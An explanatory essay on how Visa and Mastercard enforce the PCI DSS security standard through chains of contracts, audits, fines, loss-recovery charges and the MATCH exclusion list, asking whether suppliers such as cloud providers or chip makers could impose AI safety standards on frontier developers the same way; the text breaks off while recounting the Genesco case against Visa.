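# Card Networks as Private Regulators, and Whether Similar Contracts Could Enforce AI Safety Standards

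## The parties to a card payment and the question about AI

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security rules for businesses that store, process or transmit payment card data. Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the council that writes it. In most places the law doesn't require businesses to follow the standard. They follow it because their card payment contracts require it, and because failing to comply can lead to fines or, at worst, losing the ability to accept cards.

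Developers of advanced AI also buy services from large suppliers, so the card system raises the question of whether those suppliers could hold developers to safety standards in a similar way. Answering it requires first knowing who the parties to a card payment are and what each has promised the others.

### One purchase and its contracts

Suppose a customer buys a $100 coat from an online shop with a Visa card. Visa is the card brand, which runs the payment network and sets the rules for everyone who uses it. Four other parties take part: the customer, the merchant, the issuer and the acquirer. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card. The acquirer is the bank that handles card payments for the merchant and answers to the card brand for the merchant's conduct. Mastercard also counts four participants besides itself when it describes its own network to investors.

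The shop's checkout page collects the card number and sends it, with the amount, to the acquirer. The acquirer forwards the request to Visa's network, which uses the leading digits of the number to find the issuer. The issuer checks the account and approves or declines, and the network returns the answer through the acquirer to the shop within seconds. Money moves only later, after the acquirer submits a record of the finished sale. The issuer then pays the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer credits the shop. The issuer, the brand and the acquirer each take a small fee, so the shop receives a little less than $100. The issuer bills the customer for the full amount.

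After the payment, the card number has passed through the shop's systems and may still be stored there. A thief who copies it can spend from the customer's account at the issuer, and the customer usually won't bear the loss. Visa's rulebook (2024) requires issuers to reduce a cardholder's liability to zero once the cardholder reports an unauthorised payment, with exceptions for some commercial and prepaid cards and for customers who were fraudulent or negligent. Much of the cost of a merchant's careless handling of card data can therefore fall on a bank the merchant has never dealt with.

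The contracts run as follows.

| Pair | Contract between them |
|---|---|
| Customer and merchant | The sale |
| Customer and issuer | Cardholder agreement |
| Issuer and card brand | Licence that binds the issuer to the brand's rules |
| Acquirer and card brand | Licence that binds the acquirer to the brand's rules |
| Merchant and acquirer | Merchant agreement |
| Issuer and acquirer | Usually none of their own; both answer to the brand's rules |
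| Merchant and card brand | Normally none |
| Customer and card brand | Normally none |

Merchants have no contract with the card brand, which is odd because theirs is the behaviour PCI DSS most needs to change. Both big brands designed the system this way. Mastercard (2026) requires each acquirer to sign a written agreement directly with every merchant whose payments it handles, and may charge the acquirer up to $2,500 a day for each merchant without one. The exception is for merchants that use payment facilitators, firms that sign up merchants under their own agreements and pass the payments on to an acquirer. These merchants are one step further removed from the brand.

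Visa says explicitly that its rules govern its relationship with its members and their agents, and that they give third parties no contract or rights. The networks' vocabulary reflects this, since Visa's "members" and Mastercard's "customers" are mostly financial institutions, and the coat shop is neither. On its public help page, Visa tells merchants to look for their further obligations in the agreement "between you and your acquirer", and tells cardholders to take questions about a particular payment to their issuer.

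The normal arrangement has exceptions. Visa's rulebook also has provisions for merchants that connect directly to its processing network, and those merchants appear to deal with Visa itself, at least about the connection. American Express has long signed up many merchants itself, so the description fits Visa and Mastercard better than American Express.

The number of merchants probably explains much of the design. According to Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the network connects nearly 14,500 financial institutions and more than 175 million merchant locations, roughly 12,000 locations per institution. The ratio is crude, because some institutions only issue cards and a large retailer has many locations. Even so, a brand can hope to supervise 14,500 licensed institutions but could hardly supervise every café and web shop that takes its cards. Visa's network processed 257.5 billion transactions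 in the year to September 2025.

The card brand has power over the merchant even without a contract between them. Visa requires acquirers to include in each merchant agreement a right for Visa to limit or end that agreement, and once Visa has barred a merchant, the acquirer must end the agreement by the date Visa sets. The coat shop accepted Visa's authority through its contract with its bank.

### The standard and the council behind it

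PCI DSS covers any organisation that stores, processes or transmits cardholder data. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Does the PCI DSS apply to acquirers?* (2013) confirms that this includes acquirers, the banks that police merchants. The standard's requirements are technical and fairly concrete. For example, a business must make stored card numbers unreadable, install patches for critical software flaws within 30 days, and generally ask for more than one proof of identity before letting anyone into the systems that hold card data.

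The standard is older than the council that now maintains it. It grew partly out of Visa's Cardholder Information Security Program, and merchants that accepted several card brands faced the prospect of satisfying several such schemes at once. On 7 September 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa announced the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) to maintain a single standard. According to the council's founding press release, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), one purpose was to lower costs and shorten lead times by having all five brands use common technical standards and audit procedures and recognise the same approved assessors. The council's first act was to issue version 1.1 of the standard.

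The press release's description of the new body as independent is true only in a limited sense. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, the card brands that founded it share equally in its ownership and governance. Merchants, processors, banks and equipment makers may join as participating organisations, comment on drafts and elect a board of advisors.

Version 4.0.1 of the standard has been the only active version since the end of 2024. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, it corrected and clarified version 4.0, published in March 2022, without adding or deleting a requirement. Some of the new requirements in version 4.0 took effect on 31 March 2025, so businesses had about three years to prepare for them. Between 3 June and 20 July 2026, the council invited comments on whether to revise the standard again. In its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), the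 council asked, among other things, whether the impact of AI meant that particular requirements needed attention.

The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard but does not enforce it. According to the council (2012), each brand decides for itself which organisations must comply and how to enforce compliance. The council also refers questions about fines to the brands, which define them. The brands leave daily supervision to acquirers. On its *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* page, Mastercard tells merchants that they must send proof of compliance to their acquiring bank, which oversees them and reports to Mastercard when required.

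Researchers do not always describe the parties' roles in the same way. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025), which compares PCI DSS with several data protection laws, lists the council and the acquiring bank as the authorities behind the standard. Including the acquirer is fair, since it is the only authority most merchants deal with. But listing the council is misleading if "authority" means the power to punish, because that power starts with the card brands. Each brand runs its own programme, so brands can differ over who has to prove compliance and by what date, even though they all use the same technical text.

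### Rules by contract and rules by statute

Lawyers who advise companies on PCI DSS tend to describe it as regulation. Wilson and Roman, in *PCI DSS and card brands*, call it a "private regulatory system" that affects every entity in the world that handles card data. In private regulation, an organisation without legislative power makes and enforces general rules for firms that obey because of a contract, a membership or commercial need. An ordinary contract term, such as a landlord's ban on dogs in one building, is not general in this way. PCI DSS covers a whole line of activity, so a merchant that dislikes the standard will find the same one at the next bank.

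Such rules get their force from a chokepoint, a supplier that many firms depend on and cannot easily replace, so that its contract terms can work like regulation. How far the card brands fit that description is open to some dispute. Wilson and Roman regard participation as mandatory for companies that want to function in the modern economy, while Mastercard writes in the preamble to its rules that consumers and merchants have multiple payment options to use and to accept. Both can be right, because some merchants depend on cards more than others. A market stall can go back to cash with some inconvenience, but an airline that sells tickets online in forty countries would find that very hard.

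*Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* compares the standard with HIPAA, the American law on health data, and with two European Union measures, the GDPR on personal data and NIS2 on network security. A statute like HIPAA applies to a hospital in Ohio whether or not the hospital has agreed to it. The coat shop came under PCI DSS by signing a merchant agreement, and it could in principle leave by giving up cards and the data that goes with them. A legislature has to vote to change a statute, while Visa reserves the right to amend its rules at any time. Contracts also cross borders more easily. HIPAA is American law, but a card brand can put the same security standard into its contracts with banks on every continent.

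Private rules still depend on the state. If a merchant refuses to pay what its agreement says it owes, the acquirer's last resort is a court, and a merchant that thinks a charge is unlawful can also go to court. Legislatures can also override the brands. Under Visa's own rulebook, the law governs where it conflicts with a rule, though a bank that claims such a conflict may have to show Visa the specific law. For example, Visa generally forbids merchants to add a surcharge for paying by card, except where the law requires that they be allowed to. The distinction between private and public rules is not entirely clear even for PCI DSS, because Wilson and Roman count state legislation in the United States among the means of enforcing it.

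### The question about AI

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Could a supplier they depend on make safety standards a condition of service, with audits and penalties, where no statute requires it?

A safety standard might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to protect the model from theft. "A condition of service" means that a developer that fails the standard can lose the service, as a merchant can lose the ability to accept card payments. Audits matter because a promise that nobody checks provides little assurance. Penalties short of a cut-off also matter, because a supplier may never be willing to drop a major customer.

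Private companies often enforce rules because a government orders them to, and the last words of the question exclude those cases. Visa cards do not work in Iran or North Korea because, as Visa explains, American sanctions law binds it as an American company. Governments could similarly order an AI supplier to enforce safety rules, and that might be a sensible policy, but the supplier would then be enforcing a public rule. With PCI DSS, the card brands chose the rule themselves and enforce it in places where no legislature has asked for it. The test for AI is whether a supplier, relying only on a contract, could get a developer to do something for safety that it would not otherwise have done.

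The question is timely because some US states have passed laws on frontier AI while federal rules are still under debate. On 7 October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, unveiled a framework for regulating frontier AI. PYMNTS's *Push for Mandatory AI Safety Rules Gains Momentum in Washington* (2026) presented it as a possible preview of a federal push if Democrats took Congress in November.

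Four kinds of supplier could play the role in AI that card brands play in payments. Payment networks are the most literal candidate, because they already carry money from customers to the companies that sell AI services. Cloud providers rent developers the computing power to train and run their models. Chip suppliers sell the processors in the cloud providers' data centres. Model distributors offer customers another company's model through a programming interface (API), a marketplace or an app store.

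## How a card brand's rule reaches a merchant and is checked

A card brand imposes its security rules on acquirers through their licences, and acquirers impose them on merchants through merchant agreements. Merchants must in turn pass the rules on to the companies that handle card data for them. Merchants send evidence of compliance to acquirers, and acquirers send it to the brands.

### Down the chain

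The licence gives the brand wide powers over an acquirer. Mastercard keeps the sole right to interpret and enforce its rules, and it can limit, suspend or end the licence of a bank that breaks them. It can also order an audit at the bank's expense, and ask a senior executive to certify in writing whether the bank complies with a given rule. Visa (2024) requires its client banks to follow PCI DSS and to report data breaches under its Account Information Security Program.

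Mastercard also holds the acquiring bank responsible for what merchants like the coat shop do. If Mastercard learns that a merchant is breaking a rule, it may fine the acquirer, and the acquirer must promptly make the merchant stop. If Mastercard notifies the acquirer about one branch of a chain, the acquirer must make sure the merchant's other branches comply too.

An acquirer in this position needs as much power over its merchants as the brand has over it. It gets that power from pass-through clauses, which are contract terms that make a party impose the same duty or cost on the next party in the chain. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), for example, requires an acquirer to report a suspected theft of card data within 24 hours and to ensure by contract that its merchants do the same. The merchant agreement normally also includes a general promise to follow the card brands'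 rules, including PCI DSS. Merchants may not be able to read everything they promise to follow, because Visa omits some network security details from its published rulebook.

Few merchants handle card data alone. The coat shop may rent its server from a hosting company and send payments through a gateway, a firm that passes card details from the checkout page to the acquirer. PCI DSS also applies to these service providers. A merchant must keep a list of them, have a written agreement in which each one accepts responsibility for the card data it handles, and check at least once a year whether each one still complies. Mastercard also requires the acquirer to review the providers' evidence of compliance and send Mastercard a yearly attestation for each. A gateway that serves thousands of shops therefore gets questions from both the shops and their acquirers.

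Costs pass down the same chain through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Under Mastercard's rules, an acquirer must cover Mastercard's losses from the acts and omissions of the acquirer, its merchants, and the merchants' employees and suppliers. If the coat shop's hosting company leaves a database open and someone sues Mastercard over it, the acquirer must cover Mastercard's legal costs. The indemnity also covers losses from Mastercard's own interpretation of its rules, or from its failure to enforce them. The merchant agreement normally contains a matching indemnity in the acquirer's favour, so the acquirer can try to recover the money from the shop. The shop can try to recover it from the hosting company if their contract allows.

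Mastercard defends this arrangement by arguing that the bank connected to a compromised system is best placed to make its merchants secure their systems, to monitor them and to insure against a theft. An acquirer stays responsible for the merchants it had at the time of a breach, even if it drops them afterwards, so it has a reason to check a merchant's security beforehand. The argument is more convincing for a bank with fifty large retailers than for one with a hundred thousand cafés, most of which it will never visit.

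### Routine checks

Every merchant must comply with PCI DSS, but how much proof it must provide depends mostly on how many payments it takes each year. The brands use that number to sort merchants into levels. Visa merged its two lowest levels into Level 3 on 25 April 2024. According to Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026), this did not change the merchants' PCI DSS obligations. Mastercard still describes four levels.

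| Level | Visa payments a year | Mastercard payments a year | Yearly proof under Mastercard's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | More than 6 million | Full report by an assessor |
| 2 | 1,000,001 to 6 million | More than 1 million, up to 6 million | Questionnaire, often with an assessor's help |
| 3 | 1 to 1 million | More than 20,000 and up to 1 million online | Questionnaire, which goes no further than the acquirer |
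| 4 | None since April 2024 | Everyone else | None that Mastercard insists on |

Mastercard also places a merchant in Level 1, 2 or 3 if it meets Visa's criteria for that level, so a large retailer doesn't have a different level with each network. Read literally, this rule now puts almost every corner shop in Mastercard's Level 3, because Visa's Level 3 starts at one payment a year. Mastercard probably doesn't intend this, since it kept a separate Level 4 in the February 2025 edition of its rules.

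Most merchants that demonstrate compliance do so with a self-assessment questionnaire (SAQ). The merchant states whether it meets each requirement that applies to it, then signs. No outsider has to inspect its computers to confirm the answers. The PCI Security Standards Council publishes several versions for different ways of taking payments. An online shop that leaves all handling of card data to a compliant provider can use the short SAQ A, while a shop that stores card numbers has to complete the much longer SAQ D.

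Larger merchants need an assessor. A Qualified Security Assessor works for an outside firm that the council has approved, and typically interviews staff, inspects system settings and writes a report on compliance that covers each requirement. Mastercard requires such a report from Level 1 merchants every year. It also requires an assessor for Level 2 merchants that use SAQ A, SAQ A-EP or SAQ D, the three versions that cover most online shops of that size. In both cases the merchant may instead use an Internal Security Assessor, an employee whom the council has trained and certified, so even a retailer with ten million card payments a year can satisfy Mastercard with a report written by its own staff.

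The merchant chooses and pays the outside assessor, much as a company pays its auditor. Mastercard recommends but does not require that merchants rotate the individual assessors they use.

PCI DSS also requires a merchant with systems exposed to the internet to have an Approved Scanning Vendor scan them for known weaknesses at least once every three months. The council approves these vendors, and the merchant hires them. If a scan finds a serious weakness, the merchant must fix it and repeat the scan until it passes. A merchant has less influence over the result of a scan than over its answers to a questionnaire, because software does most of the checking. But a scan covers only what an outsider can reach over the internet, so it would miss call centre staff writing card numbers on sticky notes.

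The acquirer collects this evidence and must review the questionnaires or reports of merchants in Levels 1 to 3. By 31 March and 30 September each year, it sends Mastercard a form on the status of each merchant in Levels 1 and 2. For smaller merchants, it only has to show that it has a programme for managing their risks. A merchant whose sales push it up a level has up to a year to meet the new requirements.

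Some merchants don't have to prove their compliance each year. Mastercard, for example, exempts a merchant that takes at least 75% of its payments through chip-reading terminals if it stores no security codes or similar data, has had no breach for three years, and tests its breach response plan every year. An officer of the merchant certifies these facts to the acquirer. The merchant must still follow PCI DSS, but it doesn't routinely have to show that it does. The exemption is reasonable because data stolen from a chip payment is less useful to a counterfeiter, but it leaves the brands with even less routine information. Mastercard also excuses issuers and acquirers from validating their own compliance, though they must follow PCI DSS or a comparable international standard.

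### After a suspected theft

The brands demand far more of merchants once someone suspects a theft. Under the procedure that Visa put into effect on 25 June 2026, a merchant must make sure Visa is notified of a suspected breach within three calendar days of finding evidence that raises a reasonable suspicion. It should report even if it is unsure whether the breach affected any payment systems. The merchant's incident report is due three days after the notice and covers the systems and data at risk and what the merchant has done to contain the damage. Visa addresses these instructions to merchants, although it normally has no contract with them. It enforces the instructions by holding its member banks responsible for their merchants' compliance and charging the bank any fine for lateness.

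Visa then decides whether to demand a forensic investigator, a council-approved outside firm that examines the breached systems and reports to the card brands. It is more likely to do so for Level 1 and 2 merchants. The demand may follow a tip from the police, a failure to contain an earlier breach, or a common point of purchase report. Issuers produce these reports by comparing cards that have suffered fraud and looking for a merchant where all the cardholders had shopped. In milder cases Visa may accept an independent investigation by another qualified firm, but if the merchant hasn't contained the breach within 60 business days, Visa may still insist on a forensic investigation.

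Once Visa makes the demand, the merchant has five business days to sign a contract with an investigation firm. The firm must be unaffiliated with the merchant and must not have worked for it as an assessor, consultant or security contractor in the previous three years. It sends its findings directly to Visa, which can reject an inadequate report and order a new investigation by a different firm at the merchant's expense.

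Mastercard sets shorter deadlines. An acquirer must notify it within 24 hours of when the acquirer or the merchant knew, or should have known, of a breach. The acquirer has 72 hours to provide the affected card numbers, and 72 hours to engage a forensic investigator if Mastercard requires one. Mastercard approves the scope of the investigation before it begins. Neither the acquirer nor the merchant may rewrite the substance of the report or tell the investigator to withhold anything. The investigator must keep its drafts so that Mastercard can ask to see what changed between versions.

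If a bank withholds information, Mastercard may infer that the information would have been unfavourable. It may also conclude on that basis that a breach took place, but only after warning the bank and letting it show good cause. Mastercard's decisions on whether a breach occurred and who is responsible are generally final within Mastercard. The bank has 30 days to appeal against the amount it owes, but only by arguing that Mastercard departed from its own rules. Only the bank can appeal, so a merchant that disputes the findings has to persuade its acquirer to take up the case or argue with the acquirer in court.

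For smaller breaches, Mastercard lets the acquirer investigate instead of an outside firm. This is allowed if fewer than 50,000 card accounts are potentially at risk and the merchant is below Level 1, has had no breach in the past three years, and uses a payment system that no other merchant shares. The acquirer has 30 business days to finish. This is cheaper, but the bank responsible for supervising the merchant also investigates how the breach happened.

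### One breach, day by day

Suppose the coat shop has grown into an online retailer with 2.4 million Visa payments and 1.5 million Mastercard payments a year, which makes it a Level 2 merchant with both brands. One Monday morning, its web team finds that unfamiliar code on the checkout page has been copying card details to a server abroad. About 90,000 Mastercard accounts are at risk, too many for the acquirer to handle the investigation itself. The following timetable assumes that there are no public holidays and that the shop and its acquirer meet every deadline.

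| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, day 0 | The shop disconnects the affected server without switching it off, since a restart could destroy evidence. It tells its acquirer. |
| Tuesday, day 1 | Mastercard's 24 hours run out. The acquirer notifies Mastercard, and notifies Visa at the same time, two days early. The shop has secured its logs. |
| Thursday, day 3 | Both brands receive the card numbers at risk. The acquirer tells Visa whether the shop complied with PCI DSS at the time of the theft. |
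| Friday, day 4 | Visa receives the incident report. Both brands demand a forensic investigator. |
| Monday, day 7 | The shop signs a contract with an investigator, within Mastercard's 72 hours. Visa would have allowed until Friday. |
| Tuesday, day 8 | Mastercard approves the scope of the investigation, and work begins. |
| Wednesday, day 9 | Mastercard must by now have the investigator's name and confirmation that work has started. |
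| Monday, day 14 | The preliminary report is due at Visa, five business days after the contract. Mastercard's copy is due on Tuesday. |
| Tuesday, day 50 | The investigator finishes after six weeks. |
| Tuesday, day 64 | The final report is due at both brands, ten business days after the work ended. |

The first weekend is probably the hardest part. The shop has to find an approved firm that can start at once, and it can't use the security company that knows its systems best, because that company assessed it last spring. Mastercard also doesn't say when the 72 hours for engaging an investigator begin; the timetable counts them from its demand on Friday. A cautious shop would start looking on the first Monday, because when Mastercard decides whether to reduce the bank's bill, it considers whether the investigation began within 72 hours of the breach.

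Neither brand sets a fixed length for the main investigation, but Visa may charge a fee if the work is unfinished after four full calendar months. When the investigation ends, Mastercard gives the shop 180 days, with no extensions, to prove full compliance with PCI DSS. This time an outside assessor, rather than an employee, must provide the proof. Mastercard may also move the shop up to Level 1, which requires a full assessment every year.

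### What the brands can see, and who does the looking

In an ordinary year, the brands learn little about how a particular merchant protects its data. Mastercard gets two status forms a year about a large merchant and usually nothing about a small one. Many breaches are discovered only when criminals start using the stolen cards. According to FF News' *Mastercard Introduces First-Ever Threat Intelligence Solution to Combat Payment Fraud at Scale*, 60% of fraud leaders worldwide hear of a breach only after fraud losses begin. The figure accompanied the launch of a Mastercard product that promises earlier warnings, so the company had a reason to choose an alarming one. But it is consistent with Visa's procedure, which lists fraud traced to a common point of purchase first among the reasons for demanding an investigation.

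This late detection doesn't depend on the merchant's honesty, which is a great advantage. To profit from stolen cards, a thief usually has to use them on the network, where issuers can see the pattern and trace it back to the shop. The brands can tolerate weak routine inspection partly because fraud eventually exposes many of the failures. A supplier trying to police AI developers could not count on a similar signal, particularly for dangers that a safety standard is meant to prevent from ever happening.

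The routine inspectors also have conflicts of interest. An outside assessor who fails a client may lose that client to a more lenient competitor, and an internal assessor has to report colleagues' failings. The acquirer, which reviews their work, earns a fee on every payment the merchant takes, so it has a reason to keep the account.

Acquirers and merchants both have some reason to want a careful review. The acquirer is liable for the merchant's breaches, so a lax review can cost it more than the account is worth. A clean report is also of little use to the merchant if a forensic investigator later finds that the merchant broke the standard. But these pressures apply only if a breach happens and someone traces it, and they are uneven, because the brands bill the acquirer and not the assessor who approved the merchant's systems.

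Who pays doesn't fully explain these problems, because the merchant or its bank also pays for the forensic investigator. But the investigator works under stricter terms. It can't be a recent contractor of the merchant, it reports directly to the brand, and the brand can reject its work and order a replacement. Visa and Mastercard can evidently secure independence when they want it. Applying the same terms to every yearly assessment would be expensive, and there may not be enough qualified firms. For Level 1 merchants, though, it would cost little to require an outside assessor who sends the full report straight to the brand.

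## Fines, loss recovery and exclusion, and how courts have treated them

A merchant that breaks PCI DSS can be fined, charged for issuers' losses from a theft of card data, or barred from accepting cards. The card brands bill the acquirer for fines and losses, and the acquirer normally recovers the money from the merchant. To exclude a merchant, the acquirer ends the merchant agreement and adds the merchant to a list that other acquirers must check. After a large theft, the charge for losses can be many times the fine, and the main lawsuits have been about that charge.

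### Fines

The brands call a fine a non-compliance assessment. Visa publishes a schedule of fines for breaking its incident procedure, for example by reporting a theft late, missing the deadline for hiring a forensic investigator, or giving incorrect information that delays the investigation.

| Who broke the procedure | Visa's fine per incident |
|---|---|
| A bank, a processor, a service provider, or a merchant with more than 1 million Visa payments a year | Up to $100,000 |
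| A merchant with 500,000 to 1 million | Starts at $25,000 |
| A merchant with 100,000 to 500,000 | Starts at $10,000 |
| A merchant with fewer than 100,000 | Starts at $5,000 |

Visa introduced the lower amounts on 9 February 2025, but it may raise any of them to $100,000 if it thinks the facts warrant it. A café that doesn't report a breach for two months could therefore be fined more than $5,000.

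Visa may charge extra when an investigation takes too long. It allows four full calendar months, starting on the first of the month after it demands a forensic investigator, so a demand in mid-March gives a free period from April to July. After that, Visa may charge $10,000 for each full month until the investigation of a larger merchant is complete. A small merchant's bank pays a single fee of $3,000.

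Mastercard also publishes a schedule of fines for ordinary non-compliance, which can apply even if no theft has occurred. The fines rise with each violation in a calendar year. For a Level 1 or Level 2 merchant, the acquirer may owe up to $25,000 for the first violation, then $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000. For a Level 3 merchant, the limits are $10,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000. Four violations in one year could cost a large retailer's acquirer up to $375,000. The schedule lists no fines for Level 4 merchants, which is consistent with Mastercard's light supervision of them.

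After a theft, Mastercard can charge up to $100,000 more for each PCI requirement the merchant violated. It considers all the circumstances, including what the acquirer knew and intended. An acquirer that doesn't follow Mastercard's breach procedure may owe up to $25,000 a day until it does.

All these figures are maximums or starting points, so they are a poor guide to what banks usually pay. Court opinions in Visa's disputes with the retailers Genesco and Sally Beauty show that Visa fined Genesco's banks $10,000 and the payment processor of Sally Beauty's bank $25,000. A large retailer could easily decide that a fine this small was cheaper than rebuilding its network. Mastercard's rising scale makes that choice less attractive each time, but even $200,000 is a small sum for a company with millions of card payments a year.

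### Charging for the issuers' losses

In the United States, issuers bear the cost of card fraud partly because of Visa's rules and partly because of federal regulation. *Data Breach, PCI Standards, and the $6.2 Million Contract Clause* (Lande, 2019) explains that a federal rule called Regulation E generally requires issuers to reimburse cardholders. Issuers also pay to replace cards and to monitor the affected accounts more closely.

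An issuer will have trouble recovering this money from the careless merchant on its own, because the two have no contract and American courts have often refused to let issuers sue without one. In *Visa Inc. v. Sally Beauty Holdings, Inc.*, a Texas appeals court decision, Chief Justice Sudderth cites rulings against issuers from three federal appeals courts. The brands' loss recovery schemes instead move money from the breached merchant's acquirer to the issuers.

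Mastercard's scheme applies when a theft affects at least 50,000 Mastercard accounts. In simplified form, the calculation is:

charge = h × (N × c − D)

N is the number of accounts at risk, excluding cards that have only a magnetic stripe and accounts that Mastercard had already listed in an alert about a different breach in the previous 180 days. Mastercard multiplies N by c, a fixed amount per account that it sets from time to time and does not state in its public rules. It may then subtract D, a fixed deductible, because some of the cards would soon have expired or needed replacement anyway.

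The factor h is normally 1, but it falls for merchants with safer technology. It is one half if at least 75% of a merchant's payments went through chip-reading terminals, and zero if at least 95% did. At zero, the merchant owes the issuers nothing under this formula, however large the theft. To qualify for either reduction, the merchant must meet the same percentage for the payments affected by the breach, must have had no other breach in the previous 12 months, and must not have stored security codes or similar data. In the United States and Canada, merchants can earn comparable reductions by using tokens, which are numbers that stand in for the real card number.

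Mastercard's formula covers only part of the cost of reissuing cards and monitoring accounts, and it excludes fraud losses. Mastercard may also reduce or cancel the bill, for example if an approved outside assessor confirms that the merchant complied with PCI DSS when the theft happened. The issuers receive only what Mastercard collects from the acquirer, and they may have to return it if someone successfully challenges the charge.

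Visa's equivalent, the Global Compromised Account Recovery programme (GCAR), does include fraud. According to Sudderth, Visa adds together the extra counterfeit fraud that issuers saw on the exposed accounts and an allowance for operating costs of roughly $2.50 to $7.00 per eligible account.

The programme applies only if the merchant was violating PCI DSS and the violation could have helped the thieves. A certificate from last spring is no defence if an investigator finds that the merchant has since stopped maintaining its firewall, so merchants have a reason to stay secure all year. The theft must also expose certain kinds of data and cost more than a set threshold. Visa counts only fraud within a set period, ignores anything above $3,000 on a single account, and caps the total bill at a percentage of the acquirer's yearly purchase volume. Acquirers can avoid liability altogether if the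 merchant has installed enough chip terminals.

### A theft of 500,000 cards

Suppose thieves install malware on a clothing chain's tills and copy the data of 500,000 Visa cards. The chain had violated PCI DSS in a way that helped the thieves, and it reports the theft a week late. Criminals then counterfeit 2% of the cards, or 10,000, and spend an average of $400 on each. The 2% and the $400 are invented, but the other rates come from Visa's schedule and Sudderth's description of GCAR.

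| Charge | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for the late report | Visa's maximum | $100,000 |
| Issuers' operating costs | 500,000 × $2.50 to $7.00 | $1.25 million to $3.5 million |
| Counterfeit fraud | 10,000 × $400 | $4 million |
| Total loss recovery | Operating costs plus fraud | $5.25 million to $7.5 million |

Before any cap, loss recovery is 52 to 75 times the largest possible fine for the late report. Even if the criminals used none of the cards, the operating costs alone would be at least 12 times the fine. The total is $10.50 to $15 per card, which seems realistic. When the Texas liquor chain Spec's lost the data of about 550,000 cards, its payment processor withheld $6.2 million, or about $11 per card.

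The gap is narrower for smaller thefts. The coat shop's breach exposed 90,000 Mastercard accounts. If Mastercard's rate were $5 per account, the shop's bank would owe $450,000 before the deductible. If an investigator found violations of five PCI requirements, the bank could be fined up to $500,000. Mastercard's formula doesn't apply below 50,000 accounts, so of these two charges, the bank could face only the fine.

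Loss recovery also depends much more on the size of the theft than on how careless the merchant was. A national chain that exposes a million cards through one badly configured server may owe far more than a corner shop that ignores every security rule and exposes a few hundred. This is hard to defend as punishment, but it gives the strongest incentives to the merchants whose failures would do the most damage. It also gives every merchant a reason not to store card numbers it doesn't need.

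### Termination and the MATCH list

Mastercard may require the acquirer to drop a merchant that doesn't comply with PCI DSS. This would be a modest problem if the merchant could quickly sign with another acquirer, but Mastercard makes that harder with a database called MATCH (Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants), which all its acquirers must use.

Before signing a merchant, an acquirer must search the database. When a merchant agreement ends, the acquirer must add the merchant within five days if it has reason to believe that one of the listed grounds applies. It doesn't matter who ended the agreement, so a merchant can't escape by resigning first. Mastercard lists these grounds:

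- a data theft that led to fraud
- failure to comply with PCI DSS
- too many disputed payments, meaning more than 1.5% of sales and at least $5,000
- too many fraudulent payments
- submitting another business's payments as its own
- illegal transactions
- coercion of cardholders
- insolvency
- identity theft
- breaking Mastercard's other rules for merchants
- a finding against the merchant in one of Mastercard's fraud audits

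The system deletes a listing after five years. Each listing covers the business and up to five of its owners, so an owner can't escape the record by starting a new company. The search compares names, addresses, phone numbers and websites, and it also matches names that sound alike, such as "Easy" and "EZ".

Mastercard's rules explicitly allow acquirers to sign a merchant that is on the list, and Mastercard describes the database as a source of information for the acquirer's own decision. But an acquirer that signs a listed merchant may have to pay for that merchant's next breach, so many will probably refuse, or demand higher fees and a deposit.

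A merchant listed for breaking PCI DSS can be removed before the five years are up if an approved forensic examiner certifies that it now complies and its acquirer confirms this. If the acquirer won't request the removal, the merchant may ask Mastercard directly. Mastercard also forbids acquirers to threaten merchants with a listing to collect minor debts. These safeguards matter because the acquirer alone decides whether to list a merchant, with no hearing beforehand.

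Exclusion is probably a more realistic threat for small merchants than for large ones. An acquirer loses far more income by dropping a national chain than by dropping one café, and the chain's customers would be annoyed with the card brand too. The retailer Sally Beauty suffered two breaches in just over a year, and the sanction it fought over in court was a $14.29 million bill.

### The rule against contractual penalties

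A government can fine a company simply to punish it, but courts in the United States generally refuse to enforce a contract term that penalises a breach. For example, a court would not make a tenant pay a landlord $50,000 for being one day late with the rent, even if the lease required it.

The law does allow parties to agree in advance on a sum that compensates for a breach, called liquidated damages, so that they don't have to prove the exact loss later. California law governs Visa's contract with Fifth Third Bank, the acquirer in the Sally Beauty case. Sudderth explains that since 1978, California courts have presumed such a term valid in a commercial contract unless the party that objects proves it was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. The term is a penalty if the sum bears "no reasonable relationship" to the range of losses the parties could have anticipated.

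Loss recovery is fairly safe under this test because the amount charged rises with the number of exposed accounts and, under Visa's programme, with the fraud that followed. It also excludes some of the issuers' losses. Even if a court struck down the term, the injured party could generally still claim its actual damages, though it would have to prove them.

Fines are more open to legal challenge. Courts are suspicious of a single sum that applies to many different breaches. In one case that Sudderth cites, a federal court in California rejected a $2,500 charge that applied to at least nine kinds of breach, some much more serious than others. Visa's maximum fine of $100,000 covers more than a dozen failures, from hiding a theft to submitting a report late. Visa also says it charges fees for slow investigations to "incentivize" cooperation, while California's highest court has described a penalty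 as a term that operates to compel performance.

Visa could defend its fines on the grounds that it can match the amount to the seriousness of the failure and that late reports impose some costs on the network. Sudderth treated Visa's non-compliance fee as compensation for Visa's own damage, though she didn't have to decide whether the amount was reasonable. Few banks are likely to challenge a $10,000 fine in court.

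This limits what other private regulators could do by contract. A cloud provider that charged an AI developer $50 million for skipping a safety test would have to explain how much the skipped test had cost it, which might be nothing.

### Genesco and Sally Beauty against Visa

A merchant has no contract with Visa, so it must first find another basis for challenging Visa. Genesco and Sally Beauty each paid their banks and took over the banks' claims against Visa.

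Between December 2009 and December 2010, intruders used software on the network of Genesco, a Tennessee retailer, to copy card data as it was sent to Genesco's banks for approval. Visa charged the two banks, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, a total of $13,298,900.16, and the banks collected it from Genesco under their indemnities. Only $10,000 of this was fines, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee in *Genesco, Inc. v. Visa U.S.A., Inc.* (2014).

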